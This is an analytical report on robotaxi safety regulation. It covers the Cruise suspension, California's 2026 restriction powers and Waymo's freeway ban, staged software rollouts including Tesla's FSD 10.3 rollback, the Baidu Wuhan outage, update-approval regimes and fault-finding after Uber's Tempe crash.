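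After the suspension, Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and in December 2023 Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise returned cars with safety drivers to the road in 2024. That August, it recalled 1,194 driving systems that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, and installed the fix on its "supervised test fleet" (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024).

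Cruise never resumed its driverless service. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving personal cars. GM's statement is a better source for the date than the California State Assembly paper, which puts the decision in October.

### Did the suspension work?

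The suspension reliably stopped the dangerous behaviour in California because it took Cruise's robotaxis off the road. The DMV didn't have to prove a defect or wait for a repair. Because the order had no end date, Cruise had to make the case for its return. Within nine days the company had stopped driverless service nationwide and filed a recall. Austin's school district, by contrast, could only ask Waymo to pause, and Waymo refused.

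The suspension took effect immediately, but the DMV took 22 days from the crash to decide on it, and 11 from the day it received the full video. Cruise's silence was partly to blame, because the DMV couldn't act on a danger it didn't know about. But the DMV might not have moved much faster with a full account, since it also took 22 days to suspend Pony.ai after that company's 2021 crash. Cruise could have acted sooner than anyone, because the day after the crash its own engineers suggested grounding the cars.

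The suspension had no end date, which gave the DMV a lot of power over Cruise but also made the suspension a blunt measure. Cruise had an update ready within about a month, but more than a year later it still couldn't carry passengers without a driver. Some of that delay was reasonable, because the update was hard to verify and the DMV had little reason to trust the company. But because of the delay, nobody ever found out whether the update worked in driverless service.

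### Did concealment end the company?

Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Quinn Emanuel similarly called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The DMV had responded to the incidents in August by negotiating a fleet cut, and it took no action after the meeting on 3 October. The day before the suspension, a political consultant told Cruise that, according to the governor's office, the DMV was "pissed" because it didn't believe it had seen the full video.

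But the DMV learned that the car had dragged someone at about the same time it learned that Cruise hadn't said so, so its anger doesn't show which mattered more. The Pony.ai case suggests that the crash alone could have led to the suspension, since the DMV suspended that company over a collision that hurt nobody, without publicly accusing it of hiding anything.

The concealment probably did more to prolong the suspension than to cause it. Cruise could show the DMV new software and test results, but it had no similar way to prove it would be honest about the next crash. It had also lost many of the people who knew the regulators best.

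Even then, Cruise could test with safety drivers and work towards getting its permits back, as long as GM kept paying. GM said it stopped because of the time and money it would take to expand the service in an increasingly competitive market. It had little reason to mention an old scandal in that announcement, but Cruise was expensive. Rivard (2024), in *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*, puts the total spent on it since 2016 at more than $10 billion. The suspension made continued spending harder to justify, because Cruise lost its fares in San Francisco and more than a year of driverless operation while Waymo kept expanding. GM might have given up on the business anyway, though probably not as soon.

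## Can a regulator stop part of a service instead of all of it?

Cruise agreed to halve its fleet in August 2023, but California's DMV could not have forced it to, because the 2018 rules only let the department suspend or revoke a permit. Since the cut was voluntary, Cruise could have put the cars back at any time, and the DMV would again have had to choose between stopping the service and accepting the risk.

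Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to order such a limit itself, as it did in November when it barred Waymo from freeways.

### The powers of April 2026

The DMV published its first draft of the new rules in August 2024, ten months after it suspended Cruise. It adopted them on 28 April 2026, after a workshop, a public hearing and two rounds of changes. According to the California State Assembly paper, the new measures mirror the voluntary steps the department had arranged with Cruise. The DMV can now order a company to:

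- run fewer cars per day, in a given area or in any part of the operational design domain
- stay out of certain areas, off certain types of road or off the road in certain weather
- operate for fewer hours
- carry a test driver or support worker in the car under certain conditions

The paper gives these as examples, and the California DMV also mentions speed limits. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had listed the power to impose temporary limits "short of suspension or revocation" among the draft's useful provisions.

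These limits suit different faults. A smaller fleet, like the one Cruise agreed to, only makes incidents rarer. A ban on driving on a type of road or in a type of weather can remove the danger completely if the fault appears only in those conditions and the company can identify them in advance. A human on board can correct the car while engineers keep collecting data, but the company then has to pay a driver.

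To get a restriction lifted, the company must send the DMV data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The rules let the department decide how much data is enough.

### Two ways into a closed lane

Waymo began selling freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. It had already driven employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, said driverless freeway travel was easy to conceive but hard to truly master.

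The first construction-zone incidents that Waymo later listed for NHTSA happened five months after that launch. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area got into closed lanes another way, by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from open ones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. One passenger wrote online the next day that the car had "blasted through cones" and that he had felt "utterly helpless" (post reproduced in Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways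 Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

Cars could therefore still enter a construction zone after the April changes. A car can avoid the ramp if it has data on a planned closure, but once it is on the freeway it has to interpret the cones in front of it.

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, the only places that then had them. Its cars kept working on surface streets. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided a week later to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

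### The June remedy and the July return

Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and had it on every affected car by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA in an amended report of 2 July that the cars would now recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved how it identified planned closures and let remote assistance do more for a car that had entered a construction zone.

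The same report dates the first return to freeways to 25 June, four days before the last car had the remedy. That driving may have been testing or employee trips, which would have been a sensible intermediate step, but the report doesn't specify. Waymo reopened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix on 29 July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

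According to a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo was confident enough to resume "across its entire service area, including areas with construction". It could have returned more cautiously, for example by avoiding freeways with known roadworks for the first few months. It would have made fewer trips, but it would not have tested the resumed service around freeway road crews.

### The November order

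On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into the construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down.

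The DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for commercial service, on 11 November. That was six days after the Burlingame incident, whereas the department had taken 22 days each to suspend Pony.ai and Cruise. Having a milder measure available probably helped. Wrongly barring a service from freeways does less damage than wrongly closing all of it, so an official needs less certainty to do it. But the DMV could also act faster because it already knew about the incidents in May and didn't have to work out from scratch what kind of fault it was dealing with.

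The order became public only on 17 November, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo announced the same day that it had stopped freeway rides elsewhere too. By then it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto. The delay is hard to justify. If a department finds an imminent hazard to construction workers, the workers and their employers have an obvious interest in knowing. So do transport officials in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where the same software was driving on freeways.

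The DMV stressed in its statement that the new incidents had happened "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after 18 May, but it didn't specify who had imposed the restriction. Waymo's recall report attributes the May restriction to the company's own committee, and NHTSA's letter also describes it as Waymo's action. The DMV had held its new powers for three weeks when the seven cars entered the closed lanes, so if Waymo did impose the restriction itself, the DMV let the company handle the problem.

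The DMV issued no formal order in May, which was understandable because Waymo had left the freeways voluntarily. Without an order, though, no state official had to approve the return in July. An order would have kept the same cars off the same roads and given the DMV the right to examine the repair before passengers and road crews relied on it.

### What counted as proof of a fix?

The June recall and the November restriction dealt with much the same behaviour, but they asked very different things of Waymo.

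| | Federal recall, June 2026 | California restriction, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Waymo must provide | A description of the remedy, then regular progress reports | Evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle |
| When an official assesses the repair | Afterwards, if NHTSA opens a recall query | Before driverless freeway service resumes |
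| Who decides that service can resume | Waymo | The DMV |
| Where it applies | The whole country | California |

NHTSA's letter *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledged Waymo's recall and noted that the company was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The letter required eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. It did not require the new software to pass a test, and Waymo didn't need permission to return to freeways.

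The DMV put the burden of proof on Waymo. The restriction will stay in place if the DMV finds that the problems remain, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable for a decision.

The state's test is also broader than the fault described in the June recall. The June software improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was a line of police cars on an open road. So a company could fully repair the fault in its recall and still have cars that try to overtake the police.

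Neither authority has published a numerical target that Waymo has to meet, and the history of this fault shows why one would be useful. The DMV's statement mentions no incursions in the 14 weeks between the return on 29 July and 5 November. That was not good evidence that the new software was better, because Waymo had carried the public on freeways for about five months with the old software before the first incident in its recall report. Yet someone reviewing the repair in October might well have called it a success.

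Waymo can collect better evidence while the order is in force, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. It could send test cars past known closures every night and count how often a specialist has to stop the car from going in. By the rule of three, about 3,000 approaches without such a stop would rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. Fifty test cars that each passed four closures a night would need 15 nights. The approaches would have to include different layouts of cones, signs and lights, since 3,000 passes of the same closure would mostly show that the cars could handle that one. Police traffic breaks are rarer and would probably have to be staged on a closed track.

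### Restricting the cars when no fix exists

A restriction can also serve as a stopgap until engineers have a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, where a car can lose control.

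Waymo changed its operating limits that day, using weather controls and new maps to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The limits were the interim remedy, and every affected vehicle had them before Waymo filed anything. TTNews reported that Waymo said it was still working on "additional software safeguards" for the final remedy.

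A restriction was a good choice here because teaching a car to judge the depth of water from its surface may take months, while a company can tell its fleet within hours to avoid a road. The cars kept serving customers in dry weather even though the software could not yet handle floods.

The April limits were less reliable than they looked. In May a Waymo car stopped in flood water in Atlanta, and the company suspended service there, according to The Independent's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (2026). It also suspended all service in San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, SFist (2026) reported. The Atlanta car may have been on a slower road that the limits didn't cover, or on a road that Waymo had expected to stay dry.

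A weather restriction depends on the company predicting where water will collect, and a blocked drain can make that prediction wrong within minutes. A freeway ban needs no prediction, because the map shows which roads are freeways. It is also easier for outsiders to check. Anyone who sees an empty Waymo car on US 101 knows that something is wrong, but hardly anyone could tell whether a car on a wet street had broken the company's flood limits. Among the DMV's new powers, limits by road and by hour will usually be easier to enforce than limits by weather.

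### Could the ban cause more injuries than it prevents?

Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. If that is true on freeways, taking the cars off them could lead to more injuries. Some passengers would take an ordinary taxi or drive themselves, and others would stay with Waymo but make a longer trip on surface streets, which have junctions, cyclists and pedestrians.

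The evidence for Waymo's general claim is fairly strong, but it comes mostly from roads other than freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, compares the company's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. The Waymo crashes come from its Standing General Order reports up to January 2025. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human rate. The comparison covers surface streets and ends ten months before the first public freeway rides. Freeways have no intersections, so the study's largest improvement can't carry over to them.

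Suppose, as a rough estimate, that human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles and that Waymo's 82% reduction applies there too. Each million miles that moves from Waymo to human drivers then adds 0.82 injury crashes. The ban also prevents incursions into closed lanes, so whether it reduces injuries overall depends on how many of those incursions would have hurt someone.

| Incursions per million freeway miles | Share that would have to injure someone for the ban to break even |
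|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 20 | 4% |

The ban almost certainly does more harm than good if incursions are as rare as in the first row, but it is easy to defend if they are as common as in the last. Waymo's freeway mileage would show which row is closest to the truth, but neither the DMV's statement nor the company's reply gives it. The 13 incursions in the June recall and the three near Burlingame injured nobody. By the rule of three, 16 harmless incursions are compatible with a risk of injury of nearly one in five per incursion, and several of these cars drove into the same roadworks together, so they provide less evidence than 16 separate events would. The table also counts every injury equally, although a car that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill them, while many injury crashes between cars are minor.

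Even if the total favoured Waymo, the DMV could reasonably reply that an average combines the situations in which the cars drive well with the one in which the company knows they don't. A driver who kept driving through roadworks would have to stop doing it, however good the rest of their record was. The same principle applies in federal defect law. The risk also falls on people other than the passengers who chose the safer ride. The crew behind the cones relies on drivers to obey the closure and doesn't benefit from the cars' better driving elsewhere.

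This reply justifies issuing the order better than keeping it in place for a long time. The fault had come back after two rounds of changes, the DMV didn't know why, and the public lost little from a few weeks without freeway rides. If the restriction lasts for a year, as Cruise's suspension did, the lost safety benefit grows every month, and the case for a narrower restriction gets stronger.

The DMV could have started with a narrower restriction, keeping Waymo off freeways only during the hours of planned roadworks. That would have dealt with closures like those in Phoenix, but not with what happened on Interstate 280, because police traffic breaks aren't scheduled days ahead. The narrower powers look more useful for restoring service. The DMV could first allow passenger trips with a specialist on board, then driverless trips by a small number of cars at times with few closures, and restore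 the rest of the service once the cars had passed enough roadworks without entering any. At each stage Waymo would regain some service, and the department would see how the software behaved in real traffic before exposing more road crews to it.

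## When do companies roll back their own software, and who checks the next version?

California's freeway order keeps Waymo's cars away from a situation they handle badly until the company has better software. If a recent update caused the fault, the previous version may be better, and the company can reinstall it. This can take only hours, but the older version must be safe and the cars must be able to run it. The company then needs a corrected version, which may have faults of its own.

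### Releasing an update in stages

Companies test a new version in simulation before it reaches the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo ran candidate software through simulated conflicts chosen for the area where its cars would drive, then compared the total collisions and serious injuries with criteria set in advance. Waymo itself decides whether a version is ready. It also has a field safety programme for problems that appear after release, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

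Simulation can miss faults, so a company can first send the new version to a small part of the fleet and watch for crashes, hard braking and complaints. If nothing looks wrong, the company releases it to more cars; otherwise, it stops the release and reinstalls the older version.

Reloading an older version can fail because a driving system depends on maps and stored data as well as code. Waymo's repair after its 2024 utility-pole crash, for example, changed both the software and the map. If the older software can't read a new map format, the company has to restore the old map too, which may not show recent road changes. The older version also brings back any faults that the newer one had fixed. A car parked in an underground garage without a signal keeps the faulty version until it reconnects. A robotaxi company can send staff to fetch the car, but a carmaker has to wait for the owner to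 move it.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3

In October 2021 Tesla sent version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta to owners in an early-access programme. Internal tests had found that the new version was worse at some left turns at traffic lights, and Tesla had delayed the release to fix this, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Pulled The Latest FSD Beta From Owners' Cars Today*. Tesla described what happened next in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed on 29 October and amended in December.

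| Date | What Tesla did |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23 October, late | Released 10.3 (firmware 2021.36.5.2) |
| Sunday 24 October, morning | Began receiving reports of false collision warnings and braking, and within hours stopped further installations |
| Sunday 24 October, evening | Reproduced the fault, found its cause and wrote a correction (firmware 2021.36.5.3) |
| Monday 25 October, morning | Finished overnight tests and began installing the correction |
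| Tuesday 26 October | Decided on a recall |
| Friday 29 October | Filed the recall for 11,704 cars |
| 12 November | Had the correction on all the affected cars, which the amended report counts as 11,728 |

The fault appeared when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of its two driving chips was asleep. The chips could then lose contact with each other, which made the networks that interpret the car's video run less consistently. As a result, the software could calculate negative speeds for nearby vehicles, apparently as if they were coming towards the Tesla, and warn the driver or brake for no reason. Tesla received 39 customer reports in two days and knew of no crashes or injuries.

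According to the recall report, Tesla switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars, restored the nearest available software version, or did both. So some cars may have kept 10.3 without those two features, although Elon Musk announced that Tesla was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily" and Claims Journal (2021) quotes NHTSA as saying that Tesla had "uninstalled" 10.3. Gizmodo reported that other owners couldn't use Full Self-Driving at all after the rollback. That did little harm because they could drive the car themselves, but switching off emergency braking was riskier because it removed a protection against collisions. Nearly every car had the correction within days, though, and only 17 still lacked it when Tesla first filed, according to NHTSA.

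Musk defended the release by saying that it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA" (Jalopnik, *Tesla Rolled Back Full Self-Driving Beta Because Of 'Some Issues'*). He was right in general, but a test that included waking a parked car and driving off would have had a good chance of finding this fault. Tesla estimated that all the recalled cars had the defect, and its engineers could reproduce it reliably within a day of the first report.

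A smaller first stage would probably have exposed the fault too. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. If Tesla had started with 1% of the cars, or 117, it could have expected 0.4 reports in those two days and only about a 32% chance of at least one. With 10%, the chance would have been 98%. Tesla could therefore have spared most of its customers the fault by starting with 10% and waiting two days before the next stage. Data sent back by the cars might have revealed it sooner.

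Releasing software in stages is much less useful for catching rare faults. Waymo's August 2025 release took about four weeks to reach most of its fleet, but the school bus fault still reached those cars. The fault could appear only when a car met a stopped school bus, and few cars in an early stage would have met one.

Tesla decided on the recall three days after the release. NHTSA's letter of 12 October about the emergency-light update probably encouraged it to file promptly this time.

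### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many requests came at once that a backlog built up and some cars had to wait in the road.

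A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. Smith, the legal scholar who analysed the Cruise investigation, noticed that stalled robotaxis also blocked each other, so staff might have to free certain cars before others could move. That is hard to organise if the system treats each car as independent.

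Waymo paused its service in the area that evening. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Waymo was carrying passengers again by Sunday evening.

A rollback wouldn't have helped, because no recent update had caused the problem. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. By December the company had many more cars, but an older version would presumably have sent the same requests. Waymo instead began sending out an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

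The update makes cars ask for confirmation less often, so they are less likely to block a fire engine, but humans have fewer chances to correct them when they misread a junction. Waymo's announcement gives no test results, and the company apparently did not need California's approval to release the update. Waymo could test single cars at dark junctions on a closed track, but recreating hundreds of cars asking for help at once would be much harder.

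### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

A similar failure in China led to a much longer suspension. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service. Reuters reported that at least 100 had stopped. Police blamed a "system failure" and said that the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

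The most detailed account is *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese technology publisher 数智研究社. It attributes the stoppage to a loss of communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were as a safety measure. Neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed this cause. The commentary also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

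If the explanation is right, Baidu had lost contact with the cars that night, so it couldn't have moved them by rolling back their software. Each car would have needed to get off the road by itself. A proposed national standard, finished in June, would require automated driving systems to handle failures of communication or remote assistance on their own.

Baidu's Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Regulators then stopped issuing new permits nationwide, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or expand to new cities. But Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running, so the freeze limited any future risk from their cars but didn't change how the cars already on the road behaved.

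The freeze began to lift after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Residents saw Apollo Go cars back on Wuhan's streets from early July, some with safety drivers, and by August passengers could again order rides in some outer districts, where traffic is lighter. This return was more cautious than Waymo's return to the freeways that summer, but outsiders can't judge whether the repair works. City officials had promised in April to publish their findings, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its changes. Tesla, by contrast, named the faulty version and explained the cause of the fault in its recall report within a week of releasing that version.

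### Three ways of checking an update

NHTSA examines new software only after its release, if at all, while most of Europe and China require more beforehand.

| | United States | UN Regulation 156 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary update | No federal approval | The authority must already have approved the company's update process | The company files the update with two regulators |
| Before a major change | No federal approval | The authority must approve changes that affect features it has certified | The company also needs a permit |
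| Urgent repair of a defect | The company can send it at once but must file a recall | The same rules apply as for other updates | The company follows the recall rules and stops making and selling the defective cars |

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, applies in the European Union, Japan and many other places, but not in the United States. It requires a carmaker to run a software-update management system, which an approval authority audits at least every three years. The carmaker must know which software each car runs, check that an update is compatible with the car, and assess whether the update affects anything the authority has certified. It must also protect updates from tampering and keep records of them.

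The regulation also requires that a car be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state if an installation fails or stops halfway. This protects an owner whose battery dies during an update, but it wouldn't have helped with Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3, which installed correctly and then braked for no reason.

China's rules come from a February 2025 notice. A company needs a permit before it issues an update that changes the car's main technical parameters, or any update to automated driving at Level 3 or above. Other updates need only a filing. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, by the law firm CMS, notes that owners must also agree to each update. The technical guide issued with the notice, gov.cn's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, tells companies to keep both the original and updated versions of their software. Those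 copies would help an investigator check whether an update had caused a fault.

The notice was already in force when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on 29 March 2025, killing three people. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) says the car had been in an assisted driving mode shortly before the collision. On 16 April the industry ministry met nearly 60 carmaker representatives to explain how it would apply the rules. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) bases its account on a transcript that one attendee confirmed. GDN Online reported that carmakers could no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance on cars they had already delivered. ETSC describes the rule as a ban on doing this without regulatory approval. Under either description, Tesla could not have released 10.3 in China as it did in the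 United States, where customers found the fault.

### Should a regulator approve updates first?

Approval before release protects people who never agreed to take part in a test. Tesla's early-access drivers chose to try unfinished software, but a car that brakes for no reason most endangers the people driving behind it, who made no such choice. A company under pressure to release a feature may also test it less than an outsider would want. An official reviewer could insist that the company release the software to fewer cars first, or ask what happens when a car wakes from standby.

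But approval is slow, and reviewers can miss faults too. China's limits could delay new driver-assistance features by months, according to The Star's *China is reining in smart driving tech weeks after fatal crash* (2025). Tesla told Chinese customers in March 2025 that it would release its driver-assistance feature once it had completed approval of the software, according to Reuters' *Tesla says will release FSD feature in China after software approval* (2025). Delaying a repair is worse than delaying a new feature, because it leaves cars with a known fault on the road. If Waymo had waited a month for approval of its November 2025 school bus update, Austin could have expected about six more violations at the earlier rate, assuming the repair worked perfectly.

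China tries to avoid such delays by handling urgent repairs as recalls, according to an official explanation in an industry newspaper (中国电子报, *推动智能网联汽车产业持续健康发展*, 2025). This lets companies make repairs faster, but also gives them a reason to describe an ordinary change as urgent. Draft rules that China's market regulator proposed in August 2025 would ban companies from using updates to hide defects or releasing versions they had not tested enough (市场监管总局, 2025).

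A company has more reason to wait before releasing a fix when it can roll back. Once Tesla had restored 10.2 on a car, the false braking should have stopped, and the driver lost only the newest features. Tesla still started installing its fix after one night of tests. It could have given itself or a regulator a week to examine the new version with little added risk, at least for the cars that had gone back to 10.2 with emergency braking switched on. But 10.2 had been out for only 12 days, so it was not well proven either.

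Waymo could not roll back to a safer version after the power cut, because its older software presumably had the same weakness. During a long review of the fix, the cars would have remained likely to stall in another blackout. A regulator that wants to review such a fix before its release needs to restrict the cars in the meantime, for instance by requiring the company to take them off the road as soon as a large part of the city loses power.

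## How was fault established?

A company can restrict, repair or roll back its software before anyone has established fault for an incident. Deciding who was to blame can take years, partly because "fault" covers several findings, which different bodies make by different standards.

| Finding | Who makes it | Standard | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The NTSB, or engineers working for a company or regulator | The most probable explanation, with any contributing factors | Safety recommendations |
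| Defect, for a recall | The maker or NHTSA | An unreasonable risk to safety | A free remedy |
| Defect, in a lawsuit | A civil jury | State law on product design | A step towards damages |
| Traffic violation | Police, and a court if someone contests the ticket | Whether the driving broke a specific rule | A fine, or a notice to the company in California |
| Civil liability | A civil jury | More likely than not | Damages |
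| Criminal guilt | A criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt | A fine, probation or prison |

Whether a system has a defect and what caused an incident are separate questions. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was a defect although Tesla knew of no crash it had caused. The remote agent's wrong answer in Austin helps explain why a Waymo car passed a school bus, but it doesn't establish whether Waymo's system had a defect.

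The NTSB deliberately avoids determining liability. Its investigations have no opposing parties, and federal law bars anyone from using its report on an accident as evidence in a damages suit over that accident. This probably makes companies more willing to share data with the board, but it also means an injured person's lawyers have to build their own case.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, which was still in development. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

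NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | How the system classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Nowhere |
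| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

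The sensors detected her early enough, but the software couldn't correctly predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement and treated her as stationary. When it kept a classification long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would. Uber's engineers hadn't designed the system to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

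The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

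Once the delay ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision within Uber's braking limits, not just to make it less severe. By then the collision could not be prevented within those limits, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed from the moment it first detected the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 20 mph instead of 39.

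The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors would work perfectly, so these results are a best case, but they suggest that Uber had switched off a valuable safeguard.

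### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until about one second before it. Herzberg had been in the operator's clear line of sight since the sensors first detected her.

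The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, and attributed both to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

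Uber had no safety division and no manager responsible only for safety. It banned phone use and had a camera facing each operator, but it rarely checked the recordings. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars in autumn 2017, which let it run more of them. The remaining operator had to stay alert while watching a system that usually drove well, on a route she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode. People tend to lose concentration in these conditions, which is called automation complacency. The operator was at fault for watching her show, but Uber had relied on her as its main safeguard and done little to check that she was paying attention.

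### Who answered for Herzberg's death?

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. On 26 March, Arizona's governor told the state's transportation department to suspend the company's permission to test. Uber had already parked its cars, but after the order it could no longer decide for itself when to resume testing in Arizona.

Uber closed its Tempe operation in May and resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December. It put two operators in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and limited speeds to 25 mph. It also simulated the Tempe crash with its newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation was a useful check on the repair but a weak test of the system in general, because Uber's engineers already knew exactly what would happen in the scenario.

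In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case from the local prosecutor, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

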